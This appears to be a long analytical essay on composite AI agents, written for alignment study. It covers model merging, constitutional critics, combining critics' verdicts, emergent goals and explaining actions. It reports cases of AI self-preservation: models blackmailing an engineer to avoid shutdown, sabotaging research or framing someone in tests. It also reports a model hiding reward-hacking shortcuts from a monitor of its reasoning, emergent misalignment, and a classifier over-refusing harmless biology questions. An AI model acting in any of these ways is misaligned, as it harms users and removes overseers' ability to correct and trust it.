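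Averaging also treats objectives unevenly. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues (2026) merged a small model tuned to classify how harmful a request is with one tuned to refuse adversarial requests. They tried four merging methods and found that the refusal behavior overwrote the ability to recognize harm. Both objectives concern safety, so a developer might well have expected them to combine easily.

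Routing keeps each expert's feed-forward blocks intact, which probably explains much of its advantage over merging. In the 2026 conference version, Tekin and colleagues report that H3Fusion beat merging methods by 6.18%. Routed experts still benefit from staying close to each other. Morrison and colleagues' BTX baseline, which used fully independent models, scored 46.7 overall, below BAR's 49.1. BTX was better at mathematics (62.1 against 56.2) but much worse at code (32.1 against 49.9). They suggest that independent experts can reach higher peak performance but are harder to combine well.

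Joint training remains competitive with training separate experts. BAR did not quite match full retraining, and a single Llama 2 trained on all three of H3Fusion's datasets came within about three points of H3Fusion overall. However, *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together often falls well short of models trained on one of them. It also finds that the harmlessness model outperformed the helpfulness model on helpfulness tests with superficially helpful but imprecise answers. Separating the objectives avoids interference during training, but it also loses any benefit that one objective's data might have had for another.

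Some systems train the experts separately and then briefly together. *DeltaForge* (2026), a set of driving models, first runs every expert on a small sample and trains the router to favour those with the lowest errors. This gives the router a direct comparison of the experts, which ordinary next-token training does not. The method then freezes the router and trains the experts that the router selects, so that they adapt to being mixed. Both steps need only about 1% of each domain's data. After this training, the experts are no longer exactly the ones that their developers trained and tested alone.

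## Critics that apply written principles

A critic's objective is a sentence that anyone can read, while a separately trained expert's objective is spread over thousands of examples and only roughly described by a label such as "safety". *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) gives this readability as one reason for supervising a language model with written principles. The usual method relied on tens of thousands of human judgements, whose combined effect nobody could summarise.

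### From critique to reward

Bai and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, replaced human judgements of harm with about ten principles. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, and their first phase went as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt that somebody wrote to provoke harmful behaviour. In one example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
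2. The developers instruct the same model to criticise its answer according to a principle. It writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They instruct it to revise the answer in light of the critique, and the new answer advises against hacking.
4. They repeat the critique and the revision, drawing a principle at random each time.
5. They fine-tune a pretrained model on the final revisions.

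In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. The developers train a preference model on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness. The preference model gives any answer a single score, which is the reward for reinforcement learning.

The preference model therefore acts as the combination rule. Because each answer gets one score, the ranking can't contain a cycle. If three principles disagreed about three answers the way the rabbit's food, wolf and mate modules disagreed about places, the best-fitting scores would all be equal. But nobody explicitly decides how much each principle counts. That depends on how often the developers use it and how the judging model interprets it.

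Crowdworkers who compared the resulting assistants with ones trained on human judgements of harm found them less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Part of this gain may come from a change in the crowdworkers' standard. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, whereas the new ones were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and character that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It is 20,000 words long, much longer than the earlier constitution, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). The earlier constitution focused on explicit principles rather than judgement in each situation, according to *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios,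 2026).

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes three steps in the newer training. Anthropic first trains the model on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that act in line with it. It then fine-tunes the model on careful answers to difficult questions, and finally uses reinforcement learning in many kinds of environments. The second step still includes critique and revision, with Claude rereading a draft answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewriting it.

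### Critics that stay and critics that leave

The critics in Constitutional AI are used only during training. Their verdicts shape the parameters of a single policy, which then answers users on its own. One simple test of whether an agent is composite is to switch the critic off and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Deleting the preference model after training would not change the assistant's behaviour, so the finished assistant is not a composite agent, even though many principles shaped its training.

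Other critics keep working while the agent runs. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats model training and run-time safeguards as separate kinds of protection. Anthropic deployed Claude 4 Opus with a constitutional classifier, a run-time critic that can block answers on dangerous topics, especially biological ones. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that Opus refused far more biological questions than Claude 4 Sonnet, mainly because of this classifier. One blocked request, for a study plan in synthetic biology, posed no weapons risk.

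Here the language model, the classifier and the veto do make up a composite agent. Its developer can test the classifier alone, replace it without retraining the language model, and predict that users will never receive an answer the classifier blocks, even when it blocks one by mistake. Training a principle into the policy provides no such guarantee, and removing the principle takes more training.

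From outside, a single network can look like a set of separate critics. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of a trained model that has learned it will be decommissioned and could blackmail the engineer responsible. The model considers five options and rejects blackmail because it would violate the engineer's privacy, manipulate him and put the model's survival before integrity. Several critics could have produced similar reasoning, but here one network wrote all of it, so there is no separate privacy critic that somebody could question or remove.

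### Consistent critics with contradictory verdicts

A designer who uses several critics, whether in training or at run time, needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Majority voting can produce contradictions even when every critic is consistent. Consistency here means that yes-or-no verdicts don't contradict one another, and it doesn't involve ranking options.

Say an assistant has drafted an answer suggesting a magnesium tablet before bed to help with sleep. Three critics must decide whether the answer needs a warning. They agree that it needs one only if both the answer is medical advice and medical advice needs a warning.

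| Critic | This is medical advice | Medical advice needs a warning | This needs a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain speaking | Yes | No | No |
| Scope | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The plain-speaking critic rejects routine warnings, and the scope critic classifies magnesium as food rather than medicine. Each row is consistent except the last, where the majority verdicts are that this is medical advice, that medical advice needs a warning, and that this advice doesn't need one.

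This problem is called the discursive dilemma, and Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting threshold or the formula doesn't remove it. No rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective verdicts if it accepts every consistent set of individual verdicts, treats all judges alike, and settles each question in the same way from the verdicts on that question alone. The result resembles the Arrow-type theorem about modules' rankings, but it applies even when there are no rankings.

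How often the dilemma arises depends on how the critics disagree. Each critic in the example has four consistent sets of verdicts, so three critics have 64 possible combinations, 6 of which produce the dilemma. If all combinations were equally likely, the dilemma would arise in about 9% of cases with three critics and about 25% with a very large number of critics. Real critics' verdicts are correlated, so these figures show only that the dilemma doesn't require an unlikely coincidence.

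One solution is to have the critics vote on each of the two premises and derive the conclusion from the results. The assistant then adds a warning and can give a consistent reason for it, although two of the three critics judge the warning unnecessary. With more premises, this rule can overrule even a unanimous verdict. If a warning required three conditions and each critic rejected a different one, every condition would pass by two votes to one, and the assistant would add a warning that all three critics judged unnecessary.

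The designer could instead have the critics vote only on the conclusion. The assistant then leaves out the warning, as most critics want, but the critics haven't agreed on a reason, and the vote gives little guidance for the next answer. A preference model learns in much the same way, because it is trained on choices between whole answers. It could learn to score the answer without a warning higher. Someone who predicted a warning after polling the critics on each premise would then be wrong.

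In a third approach, the critics vote on the questions in order, and earlier answers settle later ones. Suppose they vote first that this is medical advice and then that it doesn't need a warning. The assistant must then reject the general rule that medical advice needs a warning, even though two critics support it. If the critics instead vote first on whether this is medical advice and on the general rule, the assistant adds the warning. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the outcome.

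Requiring more than a two-thirds majority for every verdict also prevents the contradiction. If three contradictory statements all passed, fewer than a third of the critics would have rejected each one, so at least one critic would have accepted all three, which no consistent critic does. But with three critics this rule requires unanimity, and it leaves every question in the example open. The agent then has gaps in its verdicts, like the gaps in the preferences of the robot with two vetoes, and needs a default for handling them.

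Critics could also report probabilities, which the designer averages. If the critics in the example are certain of their verdicts, the averages are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. These are consistent, because two statements that each have a probability of 2/3 may both be true with a probability of only 1/3. The contradiction appears only if someone converts each average into a yes or no, using one half as the cutoff. To act on the averages, the designer must decide how bad a missing warning is compared with a needless one, a judgment that yes-or-no votes seemed to avoid. If a missing warning is three times as bad, the assistant should add a warning whenever the probability that one is needed exceeds 1/4, as it does here.

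Finally, the designer can give all the principles to a single critic and accept its judgement. This removes contradictions between critics, but it also removes the separate verdicts, and the single critic still has to handle conflicts between principles.

### How often written principles clash

Zhang and colleagues looked for such clashes in the documents that developers write to govern their models. They took 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, sampled 150,000 pairs, and had three language models write requests that force a choice between the values in each pair. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs. They also generated versions of each request in which the user clearly favours one of the values. After discarding failed attempts, they selected a varied set of 300,000 scenarios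 from the more than 410,000 that remained.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered these requests. Claude 4 Opus then rated each answer's stance on each value from 0 (extreme opposition) to 6 (extreme support). At least two models diverged significantly in more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models did in more than 70,000. The cut-off for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which means that at least two models were three or more points apart, the distance between neutrality and an extreme.

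Models from different companies follow different documents, so some divergence is to be expected. The more revealing test involved five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each answer against the full text, and the majority verdict counted. An answer failed if the verdict was that it broke the specification or that its compliance was ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups:

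| Result for the five OpenAI models | All scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row is the best indication of a clash between principles, because if five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that complies. In one example, helping the user would have broken safety rules, while refusing would have broken the instruction to assume best intentions. Another sample grouped scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. All five answers failed in 0.7% of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

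These rates come from requests designed to make values conflict, so they greatly overstate how often principles clash in ordinary use. Even with these requests, all five models complied in about three quarters of the scenarios. A shared failure can also have other causes, such as a weakness common to all five models' training.

The numbers also depend on how the judges' verdicts are combined. When a single judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the rate in the highest-disagreement group rose from 9.7% to 49.4%. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% and o3 to 35.5%, and pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time.

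One of their disagreements closely resembles the magnesium example. A user asked exactly how a bank assesses loan applications, and the model gave a simplified example. The o3 judge treated this as financial advice and failed it for lacking a disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational. A majority vote on compliance produces a verdict in such a case but doesn't resolve whether the answer was advice, and Zhang and colleagues counted only the final verdicts.

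Models can comply with the same specification and still give quite different answers. When a user in a dangerous area asked for instructions for building self-defence tools, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others didn't, but all the answers were judged compliant. Someone who had read the specification could have predicted the refusal, but not whether a model would suggest alternatives.

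### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Critics can also have effects outside the behaviour they judge. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and produced no released model.

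Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's report. During training, hacking-related wording in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If shortcuts grew in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% would therefore make the fall in the number of mentioned shortcuts look larger than it was, and it doesn't show that shortcuts as a whole became more common.

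The model could reduce the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training rewarded both. The household robot could learn something similar if its noise critic relied on the robot's activity log instead of a microphone. Leaving vacuuming out of the log would then reduce the penalty as much as not vacuuming.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in wording. This doesn't show that the penalty also caused the extra shortcuts, which might have become more common anyway as the model learned what scored well.

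Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A critic that is useful at run time can be harmful in training, because training on its verdicts changes the text it will later have to judge. Even if developers avoid this mistake, written reasoning may not stay informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A critic that judges only written reasoning has less evidence to use with such a model.

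### Whether trained principles carry over

A critic that leaves after training can influence a new situation only through what the policy learned from it. Kutasov and colleagues studied how far this learning extends, using a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average over three such tests, and further training had very different effects depending on the examples:

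| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, all with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason more about values | 3% |
| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face a dilemma | 1% |
| Similar advice without the final rewrite based on the constitution | 19% |

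The advice data are the most informative because they differ so much from the tests. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. Yet the advice data worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas with 28 times as many tokens. They also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, where the test-like dilemmas helped less. The last row suggests that the critic's rewrite accounts for most of the improvement, though it doesn't separate the effect of applying the constitution from that of a generally better answer.

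In another experiment, documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though neither dealt specifically with blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the gains from constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

A model could also do well on a test because it was trained on similar situations, yet still behave badly in others. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on those dilemmas.

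*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides similar evidence from outside these scenarios. AI agents developed training methods for ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations.

Lindsey's assessment, published seven months after that of Kutasov and colleagues, is less encouraging. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues searched for methods that generalize and report the best ones, while Lindsey describes what often happens across Anthropic's training. A developer who has just added a principle should probably start by expecting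 the training to generalize poorly, since Kutasov and colleagues succeeded after many trials with different data.

Even when training succeeded, the principles seem to have become attached partly to a named character rather than to everything the model does. When Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in a sabotage scenario a name other than Claude, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe.

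A run-time critic would not depend on which character the policy was playing, but it may also misjudge unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's existing preference model to select good examples of behaviour in the dilemmas. It did worse than a language model with a simple instruction to reject misbehaviour, probably because the preference model was poor at recognising good behaviour when an AI acts on its own.

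## Whether the whole can have a goal that no part has

If combining parts could give an agent a goal that none of them has, tests of the parts would miss it. Critics probably would too, because a developer can only write a critic for behaviour that somebody has thought of. Combined agents often do things that no part would do alone, such as sweeping when one module prefers to vacuum and the other prefers to wait. Most of these behaviours aren't goals, so it matters how a goal differs from an outcome that merely recurs.

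### Goals, habits and regular outcomes

*What does it mean to be an agent?* describes a goal as a stable end state that a system maintains by compensating for disturbances. The household robot's battery runs down every night, but that isn't a goal, because the robot would do nothing to drain a bigger battery faster. One test for a goal is therefore to block the system's usual route to the end state and see whether it finds another.

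Psychologists also test whether behaviour depends on the value of its outcome. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains, an experimenter can teach an animal to work for a food, then either let it eat that food until it is full or hand out the food whether or not the animal works. An animal that was working to get the food does less in both cases. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before a test, the experimenters gave them either that flavour or a different one for 45 minutes. Mice with little training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. They drank as much of the other flavour, so fullness can't explain the difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if the outcome keeps too much of its value,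 goal-directed actions look like habits.

A robot passes the first test if it drags a laundry basket into the kitchen doorway when somebody props the door open. For the second test, suppose builders have covered the kitchen floor and nobody is sleeping nearby, so people in the kitchen don't interfere with either module's objective. If the robot now leaves the door alone, an empty kitchen was only a means to the clean floor and quiet that its modules already pursue. But if it still finds new ways to keep people out, it seems to pursue an empty kitchen for its own sake, which neither module was trained to do.

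### Measuring goal-directedness

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that exactly fits a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat wouldn't adapt either if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently for a cooler, so the paper counts the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. For the same reason, a trained policy with frozen parameters generally isn't an agent by this definition, but the process that trained it is. This definition is stricter than the tests of the robot, since a frozen policy can still react to a propped door that it detects.

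MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it has a certain goal. For a single decision with $n$ options, their score is

$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big], \qquad \pi_\beta(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,U(s,a)},$$

where $U(s,a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the imagined agent picks the better action. The second term is what random guessing would achieve. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The mouse then scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. So does one that always avoids it, because $\beta$ can be negative.

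An agent can score as directed towards goals that nobody gave it. MacDermott and colleagues trained agents to reach any square in a target region. The agents headed for the nearest squares, so they appeared strongly directed towards those squares. They also prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, it appears at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. An observer using this measure could therefore mistake the robot's pursuit of an empty kitchen for a goal in its own right, unless the observer also changed the circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to later work.

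Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A player who wants to win a tennis match and one who wants to win it by a certain margin may behave identically, so someone has to decide how finely to distinguish goals before measuring anything. They conclude that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system. This is a fair objection to claiming that a robot has a goal based on one score. It is a weaker objection to comparing two stated goals, because a tester can look for circumstances in which they lead to different actions.

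### An attractor and a compromise

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call a behaviour emergent if a whole exhibits it but none of its parts does individually. They attribute a goal to a group only when doing so helps predict what the group does. The goal of building a mound may predict a termite colony's behaviour very well, though it would be odd to attribute that goal to a single termite. In their software example, each moderation bot on a social network only filters out unwanted posts or increases engagement, but together the bots might steer users' political views.

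Attractors come surprisingly close to meeting this standard. In Laroche and colleagues' example with three fruits, the agent keeps walking into a wall because the parts' forecasts add up to more there than anywhere else. If somebody removes the wall, the agent can no longer stand still, so it steps towards one of the fruits. With the same discount factor of 0.9, eating that fruit would now score

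$$1 + 2 \times 0.9^4 \approx 2.31,$$

while stepping back would score $3 \times 0.9^2 = 2.43$. The agent steps back, and it goes on moving to and fro like this forever. If somebody carries it a square or two south, it returns. It behaves as if its goal were to stay within reach of all the fruit, although each part was trained only to reach its own. When two of the fruits lose their value, the agent goes straight to the third.

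But this goal isn't very flexible. The agent compares only the totals for its next step, and no component plans a route to the middle, so the agent won't pass through a worse spot to reach a better one. A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom when nudged, and it can't make a detour either. The attractor is probably best described as a stable outcome that looks like a goal only when reaching it doesn't require a detour.

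A compromise that no part ranks first can pass the detour test. Suppose the robot that adds its modules' Q-values has left its brush two quiet steps away. Fetching the brush and then sweeping is worth $0.81 \times 6.7 \approx 5.4$, more than the 4.8 for waiting, so the robot fetches it. If the brush were four steps away, the plan would be worth only 4.4 and the robot would wait instead. Sweeping is therefore a means, and the sum of the two modules' values predicts the robot's choices. Neither module has that sum as its goal, so in a weak sense the whole has a goal of its own. But only the trade-off is new, because everything that counts toward the sum already counts toward at least one module's values.

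Whether the whole has even this kind of goal depends on the combination rule. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's new pollution level by treating it as a single agent with preferences of its own. They compared the errors with those from predicting no change:

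| How the country decides | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Highest total utility, with payments that reward honest reports | 95% lower |
| Median of the citizens' votes | 89% lower |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 9% higher |

The random draw resembles the linear pool, which acts as though a coin toss decided which module picks the action. Some of the error in the last row comes from not knowing the result of the draw. Still, an observer gains nothing by treating a country that decides by random draw as an agent, while a country that takes the median vote behaves much like one. Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that a country's preferences have the same form as a citizen's, so the simulation tests for a blend of the citizens' goals, not a new kind of goal.

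A whole can also lack a goal that all its parts share. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two players with the same utility function do best if both choose 1. But if both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both choices would switch both to 1.

### The arbitrator's reward

An arbitrator with its own reward gives the whole a goal in a much fuller sense. Arbi-Q's rabbit pursues the trade-off between food and safety that its arbitrator learned from rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. Changing those rewards and continuing training would change the rabbit's behaviour, even with the same modules. This is a goal that no part has only if the arbitrator doesn't count as a part. An owner can find the goal by also reading the arbitrator's reward, but not by inspecting only the food and wolf modules.

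Actor-critic systems, a standard design in reinforcement learning, are harder to dismiss in this way. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective is accuracy, so it does equally well by correctly predicting a low reward or a high one. The actor's objective is a high prediction, whether or not the prediction is true, so neither part has the objective of bringing about a high reward.

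Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.2 for one action and 0.7 for another, so the actor chooses the second. If the world changes so that the first action brings 0.9, the critic corrects its prediction and the actor switches. If the critic's predictions had been held fixed, the actor would have kept choosing the second. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a single decision with two actions, the pair chooses as a single reward-maximising agent would, no matter how actions affect states and states affect rewards. Kenton and colleagues had already suggested describing the pair as one agent, but hadn't justified it. They also point out that a plausible diagram that treats only the critic as an agent leads to the false conclusion that the system has no incentive to influence its surroundings.

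This is a proven case of a whole pursuing a goal that neither part has. The result is unsurprising because the designer chose the reward and built the pair to maximise it. The proof also assumes that both parts respond perfectly to any change.

### Emergent misalignment

The fourth candidate is an unintended trait that a part picked up in training. The best-known example is emergent misalignment. When developers fine-tune a language model on a narrow kind of harmful example, such as bad medical advice, the model can start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to cope with boredom. "Emergent" here means that the trait was not a training target, not that it arose from combining parts.

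Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied what happens to this trait when developers merge models. They merged adapters, which are small sets of changes to the weights of a frozen model, two at a time by taking a weighted average of the changes. For each of two base models, one adapter was trained on bad medical advice and another on risky financial advice, and each had made the model broadly misaligned. They merged these two adapters with each other, and also merged one of them with a harmless adapter. A language model then judged the merged models' answers to general questions. For merges of two misaligned adapters, the table compares the rate of misaligned answers with the weighted average of the rates for the two adapters on their own. For merges with the harmless adapter, it compares the rate with that of the original misaligned model.

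| Share of the second adapter | Qwen2.5-14B, both misaligned | Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | Llama-3.1-8B, both misaligned | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Every mixture of the two misaligned adapters kept 83% to 96% of the trait. The adapters were trained on different kinds of bad advice, so a developer who knew only what each was for might not have expected them to reinforce each other.

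When a model was merged with a harmless partner, its broad misalignment also faded faster than the narrow behaviour that the developers had trained. When the partner made up 40% of one Qwen merge, the model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. The difference was statistically significant in 22 of 28 settings and never went the other way. Most of the exceptions contained either too little of the partner to have an effect or enough to remove both behaviours. A developer who checked such a merge for general misbehaviour might find almost none and miss the bad medical advice. The gap may be hard to observe in practice, because Zhou and Rodolà had scaled the partners to match. Without scaling, 10% of one strongly aligned adapter removed both behaviours.

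They looked for the reason in the adapters. When they deleted a random 40% of an adapter's entries, the Qwen model retained about 30% of the trained behaviour but at most about 10% of the broad misalignment. The model seems to store the trained behaviour more redundantly than the misalignment. Keeping only the largest quarter of the entries preserved most of both, so small weights don't explain the difference.

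Their third finding bears most directly on whether combining parts can create something new. It concerns activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One oracle had learned to classify this activity, another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third to do both. None had trained on the test task, which was to extract a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, while neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. The best merge of the single-task oracles reached only 12.6%, although it kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification skill.

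The merges fell short because they could not reproduce most of what joint training had changed. For the Qwen3-8B oracles, the best weighted combination of the two single-task adapters reproduced only 37% of the joint adapter, measured by its squared size. The remainder scored 0% by itself. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it to the best combination, accuracy rose almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

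They conclude that merging cannot create such an ability. That's slightly too strong, since the best merge did a little better than either of its parents, though it was the best of many attempts. The comparison also leaves open whether a merge could gain some other ability that the joint model lacks. But it suggests that new traits are less likely to come from averaging weights than from training parts together, which developers often do briefly after joining experts.

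Emergent misalignment is not an example of a goal that only the whole has, because one of the parts already has it before the merge. It's also unclear whether it is a goal, because Zhou and Rodolà scored answers to questions and didn't test whether the models pursue any outcome despite obstacles.

### The argument for emergent goals

The case for emergent goals has four premises:

1. An agent has a goal if assuming the goal predicts what it does, including when circumstances change.
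2. Such a prediction can succeed for a whole and fail for every one of its parts.
3. Combining parts that were trained for different objectives can produce a whole of this kind.
4. This can happen without anybody intending it.

Rajcic and Søgaard would dispute the first premise if it is meant as an objective test of which goals an agent has. The actor-critic proof supports the second and third. The fourth matters most for safety and has the least evidence. Hammond and colleagues support it with a speculative mechanism in which agents come to rely on one another, so the group's survival becomes useful to all of them. The group might then act to preserve itself, although no single agent would.

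A natural reply is that every known case traces back to something the designer put in. The attractor comes from a rule that adds incompatible forecasts, and the compromise comes from the weights on the parts. Arbi-Q's goal comes from its arbitrator's reward, and the misalignment was already in one of the models before they were merged. Even the actor-critic's pursuit of reward comes from training the critic to predict that reward. On this view, the whole never has a goal of its own, and there is nothing to examine beyond the parts, the arbitrator and the combination rule.

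The reply is right about where these goals come from, but that doesn't show that a part has them. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* distinguishes a weak sense of goal-directedness, in which mechanisms could in principle explain the behaviour completely, from a strong sense, in which only a goal could. It places the strong sense outside biology. In the weak sense, the whole can have a goal even if its parts fully explain its behaviour. The article also warns against attributing a goal to a part when only the whole has it. Saying that the critic wants a high reward would be this kind of mistake.

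In practice, the reply is a reason to inspect the combination rule as carefully as the parts. Inspecting both is enough for the fruit-seeking agent, because a few lines of arithmetic predict that it will hover. But with large networks joined by a learned router, someone could have all the parts and the rule and still be unable to work out what they do together.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a condition that rules out emergent agency. The whole is not an agent in any non-trivial sense if none of the components behind a decision would change its policy in response to changes elsewhere in the system, and if the simplified description of the whole keeps different inputs to the decision distinct. This is less reassuring about composites of frozen networks than it first appears, because it relies on a definition much like that of Kenton and colleagues, by which a frozen network has no goals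 even when it acts alone. A composite of frozen parts could meet the condition and still drag a basket into the doorway whenever it detected that the door was open.

### What a clear case would look like

For a convincing demonstration, an experimenter would first test each part alone, in the situations the whole reaches, and find that none pursues the outcome. Any reward the arbitrator has must not include the outcome either. The experimenter would then block the whole's usual route, including in ways that require a detour, and check that the whole still reaches the outcome. The whole should keep pursuing the outcome even when it no longer serves any part's objective, since otherwise the outcome may only be a means to those objectives. The supposed goal should also predict the whole's choices in new circumstances better than any weighted sum of the parts' rewards. The actor-critic doesn't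 meet this standard because the reward it pursues is already in the critic's training objective, and the hovering agent fails the detour test.

Nobody seems to have published a case in which the whole has a goal that no part has. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those based on language models. They did know of simpler demonstrations, such as a swarm of termite-inspired robots that builds large structures without central coordination. Jørgensen and colleagues have proposed applying their test to groups of language-model agents but have not yet done so. The test could be used, for example, to check whether two models that are supposed to argue against each other have begun to pursue a shared goal.

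The lack of a known case is weak evidence that emergent goals are rare, because few experiments could have found one. Studies of composite agents mostly report how well the whole agent scores on tasks its designers chose. An agent that was also pursuing another goal could get the same scores, as long as that goal didn't conflict with the tasks.

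## What inspecting the parts reveals about the whole

Task scores can miss such a goal, so people who worry about one want to look inside the agent. Agents built from parts seem well suited to this. If each part has one objective, knowing which part acted, or how much each part contributed, should explain the action. This works only if each part's label covers everything the part does, no other part does the same work under a different label, and the observer knows how much each part contributed.

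### Explaining an action objective by objective

Modular reinforcement learning comes closest to meeting these conditions, because each part forecasts its own reward and the agent adds up the forecasts. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned these forecasts into explanations. To explain why an agent in situation $s$ chose action $a_1$ over action $a_2$, they compare the two actions part by part:

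$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2).$$

The first table of values for the household robot shows that sweeping scores 3.3 better on cleaning than waiting does, and 1.4 worse on noise. Compared with vacuuming, it scores 1.9 worse on cleaning and 4.6 better on noise. The owner can see both trade-offs without knowing how the modules work.

With a dozen objectives such a list becomes hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter version. Suppose the robot has six modules and sweeps instead of waiting:

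| Module | Advantage of sweeping over waiting |
|---|---|
| Cleaning | +3.3 |
| Pest control | +1.0 |
| Floor care | +0.4 |
| Battery | −2.2 |
| Keep-quiet | −1.4 |
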